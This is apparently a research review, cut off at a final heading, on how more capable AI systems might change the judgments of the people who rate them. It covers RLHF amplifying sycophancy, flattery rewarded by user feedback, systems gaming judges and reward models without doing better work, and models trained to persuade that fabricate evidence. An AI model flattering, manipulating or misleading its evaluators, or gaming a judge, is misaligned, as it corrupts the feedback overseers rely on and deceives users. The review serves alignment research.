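# How greater AI capability could strengthen AI's influence on the people who evaluate it

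## How rewarding approval can change the people who give it

Developers of conversational AI systems use human approval to decide how those systems should behave. Paid raters compare answers, users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and professionals review work that a system has drafted. Anyone whose judgment feeds back into a system in one of these ways is an evaluator. The feedback is meant to change the system, but reading the system's outputs day after day may also change how evaluators judge. Evaluator shaping is any change in judgment caused by those outputs, compared with how the same people would have judged without them. Whether more capable systems would shape evaluators more strongly depends on how the feedback loop between system and evaluator works.

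### The loop

A language model may answer the same question bluntly once and warmly the next time. Evaluators approve some outputs and reject others, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more likely. Evaluators then read more outputs of that kind. If this changes their later judgments, the next round of training uses the changed judgments.

No step in this loop requires a plan. Blind selection makes outputs that won approval more likely, without any representation of why they won or what they do to the evaluator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the incentive to influence people from the intent to do so. A system has the incentive when influencing people raises its reward in training. It has the intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. A system can have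 the incentive without the intent, and it may also fail to act on the incentive because data were scarce or training was short.

The last step of the loop, in which exposure to a system's answers affects evaluators' later judgments, can work in either direction. If warm answers make evaluators like warmth more, each round of training strengthens the preference that the next round rewards. If evaluators instead tire of warmth, their votes train the system to be less warm.

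### How approval enters training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) divides into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a model on example answers. Next, raters compare outputs for the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting human judgment. Finally, developers train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

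*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what the third stage does in the ideal case. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference between two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other.

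Suppose, as a made-up example, that a user has made a mistake. The model agrees with the mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45, which makes the reward gap about 0.2. With β at 1, agreeing answers rise from 50% to 55% of the total. With β at 5 they reach 73%, and with β at 10 they reach 88%. Optimization can thus amplify raters' existing slight preference into a strong habit in the model. The same reward gap changes very little if the model almost always corrects the mistake to begin with, because optimization needs variation in the model's answers.

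Companies also train on reactions from ordinary users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) built a reward model to predict whether a chatbot message would receive a "Love" reaction (a heart), which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this prediction and tested each on at least a million prompts from live traffic. The version with the moderate weight drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the one with the heaviest weight drew 28% more. The heaviest-weight version also became bubblier in tone, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When pushed too far, the training also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is a simple example of blind selection. Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages that resemble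 such endings scored well.

Approval can also decide which trained model reaches the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small test seemed to like the update, while some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment, but three days after the rollout it began withdrawing the update, which had flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

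Standard RLHF treats the evaluators' preferences as a stable target. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and the rater's choice, but not what the rater had seen before. If earlier outputs had changed a rater's judgment, the data would therefore not show it.

### Catering, misleading and shaping

Suppose a rater grades summaries of medical reports and likes them short. If training makes the summaries shorter, the system is catering, which means giving evaluators what they already approve of and leaving their standards unchanged. If a summary omits an important finding and the rater approves it without having read the full report, the summary has misled the rater about one output. The rater's standards are still the same, so the rater would reject the summary after seeing the report.

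Shaping, in the full sense, changes the rater's standards. After reading several hundred summaries that leave out every uncertainty, the rater might start to treat any mention of uncertainty as a flaw, and mark down a careful summary they would once have preferred. Giving them the full report would not reverse that judgment, because it no longer results from missing information.

People often confuse these cases, partly because all of them raise approval and one can lead to another. Catering changes what evaluators read, which may in time change what they expect. But evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The extra hearts at Meta show that a system can learn to fit an existing habit, but not whether anyone's taste changed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar habit among users of another set of chatbots, who tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery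 is common. Its developers judged models that predict such signals too easy to exploit for direct training and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the response should correct or qualify what they said. It can belong to any of these categories. It caters to users who want agreement, misleads users who take it for an independent opinion, and would shape users if it led them to expect agreement and give lower ratings to advisers who withhold it.

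### Influence and legitimate learning

The test for shaping is whether a person's judgment differs from an estimate of what it would have been without the system. Comparing it with the person's earlier judgment is not enough. As Carroll and colleagues note, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are for the better, as when a news service keeps a reader informed. Feedback also drifts in practice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that in three of four settings, models that learned from people's earlier answers became less and less accurate at predicting some participants' later answers.

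*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) is the largest measurement of how evaluators' standards move. It analyzed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can also vote that both are bad. The analysis kept only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Such votes made up 17.1% of the total over the whole period. Individual voters cast more of them over time, and newcomers who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

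People's standards rose even though the systems they were judging had not changed. The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more after using better models elsewhere, which would count as influence from AI systems in general. Chen and colleagues could not confirm this, because the voting log does not record which systems each person had used. The drift does not seem to result from selecting models for approval, since it lowered the models' approval. It resembles the way buyers come to expect more as the products on a market improve. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes a similar shift on a smaller scale, in which people who watch an agent learn a task first reward it for trying and later only for succeeding. The feedback it analyzes was inconsistent over time in the longer tasks, which fits this proposal but could also be noise.

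A change in judgment may be legitimate learning even when an AI system caused it. A programmer who reviews AI-written code for a year may start rejecting a pattern that once seemed fine, because the reviews revealed the bugs it causes. The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* calls a change illegitimate when something significantly impedes the person's ability to take part in it and correct its course. The programmer can state the reason for the new standard and drop that standard if the reason proves wrong, whereas someone who has gradually come to mistake confidence for accuracy has no such reason to examine.

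A commenter on the essay proposes a stricter rule of judging a system's actions by the values the person would have held without it. This would block many harmful changes, but also good ones that only the system would have brought about. For measurement, it is simpler to ask separately whether the system influenced the person and whether that influence was acceptable. Comparing the person's values with those they would have held without the system answers the first question, and the person's ability to examine and reverse the change helps answer the second.

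### How strong the pull toward agreement is

If evaluators reward agreement only weakly, the loop has little to amplify. The best-known evidence that people do favor agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in both experiments, and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions.

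The same conversations also affected how participants judged their own conduct. In the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. So one exchange can both change a person's judgment and win their approval, as the loop requires. But the judgment concerned a single quarrel, and the experiment did not test whether participants applied different standards to later answers. Nor did anyone train a model on their altered views.

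The 9% figure also depends on the comparison. In the live experiment, the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), adds a third experiment, which widens the range to 9–15%, and acknowledges that none of the experiments had a neutral condition. The difference in ratings may be partly due to participants disliking being condemned, and the difference in self-judgment may be partly due to condemned participants becoming less sure of themselves.

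In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), two hundred people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, including an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. They rated the version told to put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the most sycophantic version 4.47. Yet neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary chatbot, which already agreed with users more than 70% of the time on standard tests. These ratings suggest that seeking approval would discourage a model from becoming less agreeable than usual but give it little reason to become more so. However, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement. Participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no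 significant difference between versions.

Votes that developers can use for training suggest a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and by 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

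The exception is moral and interpersonal claims that the grader labelled invalid, where the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so the larger gap there fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters favor agreement most when they are the person being agreed with. The datasets also differ in other ways, including their instructions and mix of questions, so this comparison cannot establish whether the conjecture is true.

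Reward models trained on such data show the same unevenness. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they then selected the highest-scoring of several responses, selecting from a larger number increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A preference for agreement can therefore be weak on average but have strong effects on particular kinds of prompts. Personal disputes, where users have the most at stake in being told they are right, appear to be one of those kinds.

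### Proposed amplifiers

Greater capability might strengthen the loop in several ways. Fluent dialogue allows a system to answer an evaluator's objections as they come up, which a fixed text cannot do. A user model, which is what a system infers and represents about the person it is talking to, could help it find the argument or tone that works on that person. Personalization, or using data about a person to change outputs, could extend this tailoring to everyone who uses a system, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that supplying a matching user profile already increases inappropriate agreement. Training that counts rewards further into the future (a longer optimization horizon) could favor outputs that change an evaluator now and gain approval later. This is one route to what researchers call auto-induced distributional shift. Repeated use by the same person gives small effects time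 to add up. When one system serves a large share of evaluators, it could move many of them in the same direction at once, leaving fewer unaffected people to compare them with.

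## How to tell a change in kind from a gain in speed

A more capable system might produce the same results as slower training, only sooner. It might also produce results that the loop between outputs and evaluators could not otherwise produce. Developers can handle a faster loop by checking it more often, but a new kind of influence may escape the same checks however often they run. Blind selection is a good baseline for telling the two apart because it requires only varied outputs from the system.

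### Selection round by round

Suppose people describe a personal problem to a chatbot, which sometimes validates what they did and sometimes gives a plain answer. Evaluators approve 60% of the validating answers and 50% of the plain ones. After each round, the developer keeps the approved answers and retrains the model to produce the two types in the same proportions as in the kept answers. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a validating answer by 60/50, or 1.2. If validating answers start at 10%, their odds are 1 to 9, and they reach half of all answers in about 12 rounds.

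Now suppose a better writer makes validation more appealing, so evaluators approve 75% of validating answers. The multiplier becomes 1.5, and validating answers make up half of the total after 5 to 6 rounds. The end state is the same, with almost every answer validating.

| Approval of validating and plain answers | Multiplier per round | Rounds to 50% | Rounds to 99% | Final approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
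| 60% and 50% | 1.2 | about 12 | 38 | 60% |
| 75% and 50% | 1.5 | 5 to 6 | 17 | 75% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 5 to 6 | 17 | 60% |
| 60% and 50%, with the 50% falling toward 40% as validation spreads | 1.22, rising to 1.5 | 10 | 23 | 60% |

In the third row, the evaluators change. Suppose exposure to validation has made plain answers seem cold, so evaluators approve only 40% of them. The multiplier is again 1.5, although the outputs are no better than before. In the last row, the change happens gradually, and most of the time saved comes late, once evaluators are seeing a lot of validation.

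A developer would have to save some plain answers from the first round and show them to evaluators again later to tell whether the evaluators had changed or the answers had improved. How fast validation spreads does not distinguish the two, and the final approval rate settles at 60% whether or not the evaluators have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the same logic when they tracked votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same.

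*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the rule for users who pick a favorite from several candidates. An output's share is multiplied each round by a factor that depends on how its reward compares with its rivals', and this factor is always smaller than the number of candidates. If an image generator offers four pictures at a time, no type of picture can more than quadruple its share in one round. A model that trains only on the chosen outputs converges on the best-rewarded outputs it could produce at the start.

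Ferbach and colleagues also show that if users choose from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one ideal RLHF run with the pressure β set to t. So if the evaluator does not change, increasing the pressure has the same effect as selecting for more rounds.

Even a reversal of direction can result from a gain in speed alone. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with very high rewards can become the most common as pressure grows. In a made-up case, half of a model's answers correct the user and earn a reward of 1. Almost all the others agree mildly and earn 0, but one answer in a thousand flatters the user so well that it earns 5. When the pressure, β, is 1, the share of answers that agree with the user falls from 50% to 32%. When β is 3, it rises above 99%. Three rounds at the lower pressure lead to the same result, provided that the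 rare flattery turns up among the samples, so the difference between the two models need not reflect a new ability.

These results assume a fixed evaluator. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let a simulated user's preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. They proved that if the model trains only on chosen outputs, any type of output with distinct features can permanently take over the model's outputs if it starts with a large enough lead in both the outputs and the user's preferences. The preferences then settle on it too. Offering more candidates per round only speeds this up.

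They also tested the idea on a model that generates ten kinds of image. With a simulated user who preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of images to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and a user who preferred cats shifted the model toward cats. These runs mainly demonstrate selection, because a preference that starts at airplanes has no room to drift. When 90% of the training images came from a balanced outside collection, the proportions stayed close to even with either starting preference.

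### What selection cannot reach

Blind selection can only amplify what the model produces. Suppose a strategy would win over almost any evaluator but has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each sample. If the developer collects a million samples a round, the strategy will take about 1,000 rounds on average to appear once. Multiplying its odds by 1.2 each round would take it from one in a billion to half of all outputs in about 114 rounds, but that calculation is misleading here because the odds can't start multiplying until the strategy has appeared and someone has approved it.

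Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues measured this limit in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They trained several language models to produce one exact movie quotation, rewarding them only when the full quotation appeared. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training produced it 99.9% of the time afterward. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, one that started at 0.3% reached 0.7%, and one that had never produced it in 10,000 attempts still never did. The researchers then taught this last model to produce the quotation 43% of the time. The same reward training then brought it to 100%, so the obstacle had been the low starting chance.

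*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a simplified language model with one correct response to each prompt. The number of ratings the model needs is inversely proportional to its starting chance of success. If a response consists of 20 choices with 10 options each, a random guess has a 1 in 10^20 chance of being correct. But if the model receives feedback after each choice, the number of ratings it needs grows with the number of choices instead of exponentially.

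Graded feedback helped in the experiments too. When Clay and colleagues rewarded outputs for being close to the quotation, the model that had started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, rewarding only the final answer raised another model's success from 4% to 10%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. But the researchers knew the solution and designed the partial credit to lead to it.

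This matters because human approval is often graded too. A reward model scores every answer, so half of a persuasive strategy may earn some of the approval that the whole strategy would. Suppose the one-in-a-billion strategy consists of nine separate choices, each with a 10% chance. If each choice wins approval by itself and its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, each will be at about 50% after 12 rounds, and all nine will occur together about once in 500 outputs. If only the complete combination wins approval, selection can't favor it until it turns up by chance. Strategies that reduce approval at first and raise it only later are even harder to select for.

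Evidence from real training shows mostly small changes in a model's word choices. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a text where reinforcement learning had clearly changed these choices. With one training method, only about 5% of the words that became the model's top choice at those points had a probability below 1% before training. With another method, almost none did. So training mostly promoted words that were already plausible. But many plausible words can add up to an answer that the original model would almost never have written, so these figures do not show that whole strategies were already common.

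A more capable system can raise the starting chance directly. If it works out the one-in-a-billion strategy by reasoning about the evaluator and uses it in one answer out of a thousand, the strategy will appear about a thousand times in the first round. With a multiplier of 1.2, the strategy will make up half of all outputs after about 38 rounds.

Changing a model's instructions can have a similar effect without retraining. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the share of a system's explanations that passed a judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

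### Finding the flaws in a judge

Wahi's case is an example of a general argument about optimizing for what looks good to a judge. Any judge overrates some outputs. If a system picks the highest-rated of many options, the judge has probably overrated the winner, and the overrating is likely to grow with the number of options. As Wahi notes, however, this happens only if the judge overrates some outputs more than others. A judge who gives every answer one point too many still ranks them correctly.

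In online discussions, some alignment researchers put this argument in terms of bits of selection, each of which halves the number of candidates. In their example, an AI system writes proposals for making AI safe. Of all possible texts of a certain length, perhaps 2^1000 are coherent English, 2^200 of those look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of the promising ones are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have one chance in 2^100 of being correct. Further selection for looking promising would not help, because the wrong proposals look promising too. The missing 100 bits would have to come from something else, such as good reasons to trust the process that wrote the proposal. More careful review would narrow the gap, but in the example even five years of expert thought leaves 2^150 proposals that look correct.

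The numbers are invented, but the same units show how little sampling alone can do. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines a formula for how far choosing the best of n samples can shift a model's outputs. The limit, log n − (n−1)/n, is about 18.5 bits for a million samples. In some of the paper's simulated cases, the outputs stopped changing as n grew, until n was large enough to find the next rare, high-reward outcome. In the invented example, getting from coherent English to promising proposals would take 800 bits, so a system that can write promising proposals must get nearly all of those bits from what it already knows.

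The weakest step in the argument is that the count treats all promising proposals as equally likely. A model that has learned from mostly honest work would not choose among them at random. By the same count, nearly every promising proposal written by a person would be wrong too. Defenders reply that people make honest mistakes, which have not been selected for getting past a reviewer. How much this difference matters probably depends on the review. Fooling a reviewer who has five minutes may be easier for a system than doing good work, but a long review with well-informed critics could make good work easier.

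The alignment researcher Alex Turner attributes the problem to designs that make a high score from a grader the system's main goal. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants a parent to judge them hardworking. As the children become more intelligent, only the second has a reason to look for the parent's blind spots. Training on approval could in principle produce a system like either child, so the argument about judges does not prove that every system trained on ratings will search for flaws in its raters.

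Turner's distinction does not make blind selection safe, because selection keeps any output that exploits a flaw, if it happens to appear and wins approval. But the distinction helps explain where capability would matter. A system that aims for a high score can predict an evaluator's reactions and discard thousands of ideas before showing one, so the number of outputs evaluators see would no longer limit its search. Most of what it found would mislead evaluators rather than shape them.

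### Four tests

The four tests below are a yardstick devised for this question, not an established standard. A system's influence differs in kind from that of blind selection to the extent that:

1. the system reaches outcomes that blind selection would not reach in a realistic time;
2. it works on an evaluator from whom it has had no feedback;
3. its influence varies by evaluator, so that averages hide it;
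4. it weakens the feedback that would correct it.

Whether a wait is realistic depends on how often developers retrain. If they retrain once a week, the 12 rounds in the first example take three months, and waiting for the one-in-a-billion strategy takes about 19 years. Making the rare strategy common therefore passes the first test, but raising approval of validation from 60% to 75% does not.

Success with a new evaluator is weak evidence of a change in kind if that person resembles the earlier ones. A chatbot trained by people who like validation will also please a newcomer who likes it. A better test would use someone who finds validation patronizing. A system that had only learned a fixed habit of validating would keep doing it and lose approval, whereas a more capable one might notice the irritation in the person's first reply and become blunt. Selection across many earlier users may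 have produced this skill, but the system no longer needs more training to adapt to each new person.

Averages can conceal large effects. If a system changes the judgments of 5% of evaluators by 40 points and leaves the rest alone, the average change is only 2 points. Missing that effect is worse if the 5% are particularly vulnerable. If the system raises the judgments of half the evaluators by 10 points and lowers those of the other half by 10, the average does not change. However, differences between people are not enough to prove that the system is adjusting its outputs to each person, because people also react differently to identical outputs. To test whether the adjustments cause the variation, an experimenter could give some people the outputs that the system had written for others.

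Feedback corrects a system when evaluators object to how it has changed, as when they tire of warm answers. But if they have come to hear plain speech as rude because of months of warm answers, they stop objecting.

Correction can also fail without any change in the evaluators. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training in which developers keep updating the reward model with ratings of the language model's latest outputs. The analysis shows that these updates, which are meant to repair the reward model's errors, can reinforce them when the language model is myopic, meaning that training optimizes it only for immediate reward. The language model moves toward outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those outputs strengthens the mistake. In small experiments, this was especially likely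 when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued.

In that analysis, people's values stayed fixed and the language model did not plan ahead. Weak correction alone therefore does not show that capability has added anything. The fourth test needs a comparison with a less capable system in the same loop.

### Whether "kind" is only a large difference of degree

A skeptic might object that a difference in kind is only a large difference of degree. For the first test, this is largely correct, because what counts as a realistic time depends on the budget. A developer who collected a billion samples a round, instead of a million, would have a 63% chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion strategy in the first round. The model that Clay and colleagues started at 0.5% improved somewhat, and might have learned the quotation with more training.

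The objection is weaker for the other tests, because more of the same data does not solve the problems they involve. If a system moves half of its evaluators up and half down by the same amount, the average change will be zero whether researchers study a thousand people or a million. They would need to look at individuals. Likewise, no number of ratings from people who enjoy validation will show how to win over someone who dislikes it, unless that person also likes some of the same things they do.

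A gradual change can also alter where a process ends. Wei and colleagues' model has many possible end states when it trains only on its own chosen outputs, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. With a large enough share of outside data, it has a single end state that it reaches from any starting point. The share can change smoothly, but the number of end states cannot. (Their proof requires far more outside data than the 90% that was enough in their experiment.)

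Correction has a similar threshold. If evaluators' objections reduce an error by 10% each round, less than 1% of it remains after 50 rounds. If their objections weaken until the error grows by 10% each round, it is more than 100 times as large after 50 rounds. A small weakening may be enough to switch the error from shrinking to growing, and asking the same evaluators more often will not reverse this if they no longer see the error as a fault.

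## Fluent dialogue

In a conversation, an AI system can answer the objections a person actually raises, while a fixed text can answer only those its author expected. The person's next message then shows whether the answer worked. Chatbots also write hundreds of words within a second, so they can present far more claims in ten minutes than a human partner could type. Suppose a lawyer is reviewing an AI system's summary of a contract and asks why it leaves out a termination clause. A note attached to the summary may not mention that clause, but a chatbot can defend the omission and, if the lawyer still objects, try another argument.

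The chatbot can also give in to an objection. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press a model to accept a wrong or alternative answer to factual questions. Under this pressure, an ordinary version of the model was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for a version told to put accuracy first and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Training on approval may therefore teach a system to agree with objections. If the chatbot agrees that the clause belongs in the summary, the lawyer's standards stay the same, but if it successfully defends the omission, the lawyer may start to accept summaries without such clauses.

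### Conversation compared with a fixed message

Most of the evidence on whether conversation changes minds comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns without losing pay. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

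Some participants instead read a 200-word argument written by the same model. Conversation moved opinions 2.9 points further than this fixed message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.5's fixed message alone moved opinions by 6.9 points.

However, reading 200 words takes about a minute, so people in the conversations also spent longer on the topic and saw more arguments. The comparison cannot separate the benefit of answering objections from the benefit of saying more. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give some participants a long text containing the claims the model had made to someone else.

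A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If conversations had an equally lasting effect on evaluators' standards for AI outputs, the change would last through several rounds of weekly retraining. But the study's participants were judging policies, and standards for AI outputs may be more or less stable than political opinions.

### Larger models and better-chosen replies

The models in these experiments differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computation used to train them. Overall, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, where the gain was 1.8 points. Among models that their developers had trained for conversation, the estimated gain was 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.2 to 1.9.

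Differences in training after the initial, most expensive stage mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, which was presumably the same size. On the overall trend, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. Capability, measured by size, therefore seems to predict a commercial chatbot's persuasiveness only weakly.

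The researchers also tested whether they could make models more persuasive by selecting their replies. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the model under test wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which had been 7.3 points. It made a small open model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models with their developers' own training started at 9.8 points and gained 0.6.

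This procedure resembles blind selection, except that it rewards changed opinions instead of approval. It also shows why a signal at every turn is valuable. Choosing among 12 candidates at each of seven turns requires only 84 candidate replies but allows 12^7, or about 36 million, different sequences, which would be impossible to test on people as complete conversations. Step-by-step feedback made rare combinations easier to reach in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's mathematical example for the same reason.

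Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained little because their replies were more alike, which left the reward model with less variety to select from. If so, selecting among a polished model's replies is a poor way to make it more persuasive, and larger gains would have to come from changing what the model writes.

### More claims and lower accuracy

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts. The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and so did "deep canvassing," in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens at length. Giving the model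 personal information about the participant never added more than a point.

Deep canvassing depends more on dialogue than the other methods, yet it was among the weakest, which makes it doubtful that conversation persuades mainly by responding to the individual. Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, predicted persuasive effect better. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with developers' own training. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

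The researchers used an AI model to check facts and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
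|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that being false did not make a claim more persuasive. A model told to fabricate made more false claims than one told to be informative, but was no more persuasive. False claims had no additional effect in any of the three experiments once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of true ones.

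Direct training on persuasion can reward fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's central criminal court. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to convince a juror, and was rewarded almost entirely for the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction. With a stubborn juror who began at 10%, training raised one model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they argued for house viewings or changes in diet.

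As training continued, the models became worse at recognizing their own fabrications, so some of the false claims were errors that training had rewarded rather than deliberate deception. Combining guidance on honest methods with penalties for dishonest ones balanced persuasion and honesty better than either did alone. But the juror in these trials was another language model, and people may respond differently, as the table's last row suggests. The experiment shows what can happen when models are trained to change a listener's beliefs and the listener is easy to deceive.

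### AI against expert human persuaders

Comparisons with skilled people can show whether a chatbot argues better than they do or only faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants discussed one of ten UK policies with a person or an AI system, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

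The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a nonpolitical topic. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, the AI systems outperformed professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Across the experiments, the AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

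Forty-three debaters then returned for coaching. During two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, review their own conversations, and see what it would have written at any point. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

In the same experiment, the researchers made the AI's messages shorter and slower. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters in the first experiment had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When its messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a range of uncertainty from −1.7 to 1.6.

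The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People and AI did not differ significantly in persuasive effect once the analysis accounted for the number of claims. These results are consistent with the idea that making more claims caused more persuasion, but the experiment changed message length, speed and number of claims together. Long, rapid messages may also persuade because they leave less time to think of counterarguments.

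Additional claims seem to bring diminishing returns. At the 2025 experiments' rate of 0.3 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, that amount is about 2.6 points. To gain another 2.6 points, the AI would have to double its claims to 74 in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 11 seconds. This rough estimate suggests that people's reading speed would limit further gains from writing faster.

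The effects also faded. Among participants surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Immediately after the conversation, the AI had a 14.7 pence lead in getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but that lead was also undetectable about four and a half months later.

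### Whether the advantage is more than speed

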